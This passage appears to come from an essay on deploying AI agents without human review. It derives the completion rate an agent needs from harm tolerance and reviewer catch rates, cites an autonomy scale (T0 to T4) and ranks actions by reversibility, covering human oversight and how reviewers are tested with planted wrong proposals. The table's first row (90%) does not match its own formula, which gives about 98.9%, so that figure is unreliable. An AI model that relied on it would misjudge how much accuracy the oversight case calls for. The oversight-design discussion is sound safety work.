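An agent that completes 90% of its tasks may be useful when it assists a person but unacceptable when it replaces one. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite frequent mistakes because programmers review the suggestions before using them. When nobody reviews an agent's output, every failure reaches a customer.

The required completion rate follows from two numbers. Let h be the share of runs in which the shop can accept harm to a customer, and c the share of failures that somebody catches in time to prevent it. Then

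$$\text{required completion rate} = 1 - \frac{h}{1-c}$$

The next table sets h at 1%. The third catch rate, 23%, is the share of silent failures that the shop in the earlier example found within a week. The other catch rates are invented.

| How the agent makes refunds | Failures caught in time | Required completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Staff check each refund carefully | 90% | 90% |
| Staff approve almost everything | 20% | 98.75% |
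| No review; the shop can cancel within seven days | 23% | 98.7% |
| No review; refunds are final | 0% | 99% |

Careless review is little better than none, so Hsu and colleagues classify an agent by what its reviewers actually do. Their scale runs from T0, for agents that can't act, to T4, for agents that act without real-time approval. At T2, a person approves every important action. If the logs show that reviewers approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3, the level for agents that handle the whole task and ask for help when unsure. A company can measure reviewers' catch rate by occasionally adding a harmless but wrong proposal to the queue and blocking the action in case somebody approves it.

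The third row shows that being able to undo an action helps only if the failure is found in time. The shop has a week to cancel a wrong refund, but this helps little because most failures take longer to find. Faster detection would lower the required rate as effectively as better review.

Hsu and colleagues rank twelve classes of action mainly by how hard they are to undo. Drafting a message is fully reversible, placing a temporary hold on an account is partly reversible, and sending money is irreversible. By reversibility alone, they consider an unsupervised agent that only reads data less risky than one that prepares a bank transfer for one-click approval, but access to sensitive data can change that order.

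The acceptable share of harm also depends on how severe the harm is. One percent may be tolerable for a $38 kettle, because the shop can apologise and pay again. For a $20,000 transfer to a stranger, the shop would need a far smaller h and a completion rate too high to confirm with a few hundred test runs. A person should keep handling such transfers until the shop has either a control that makes the failure impossible or a much longer record of the agent's work.
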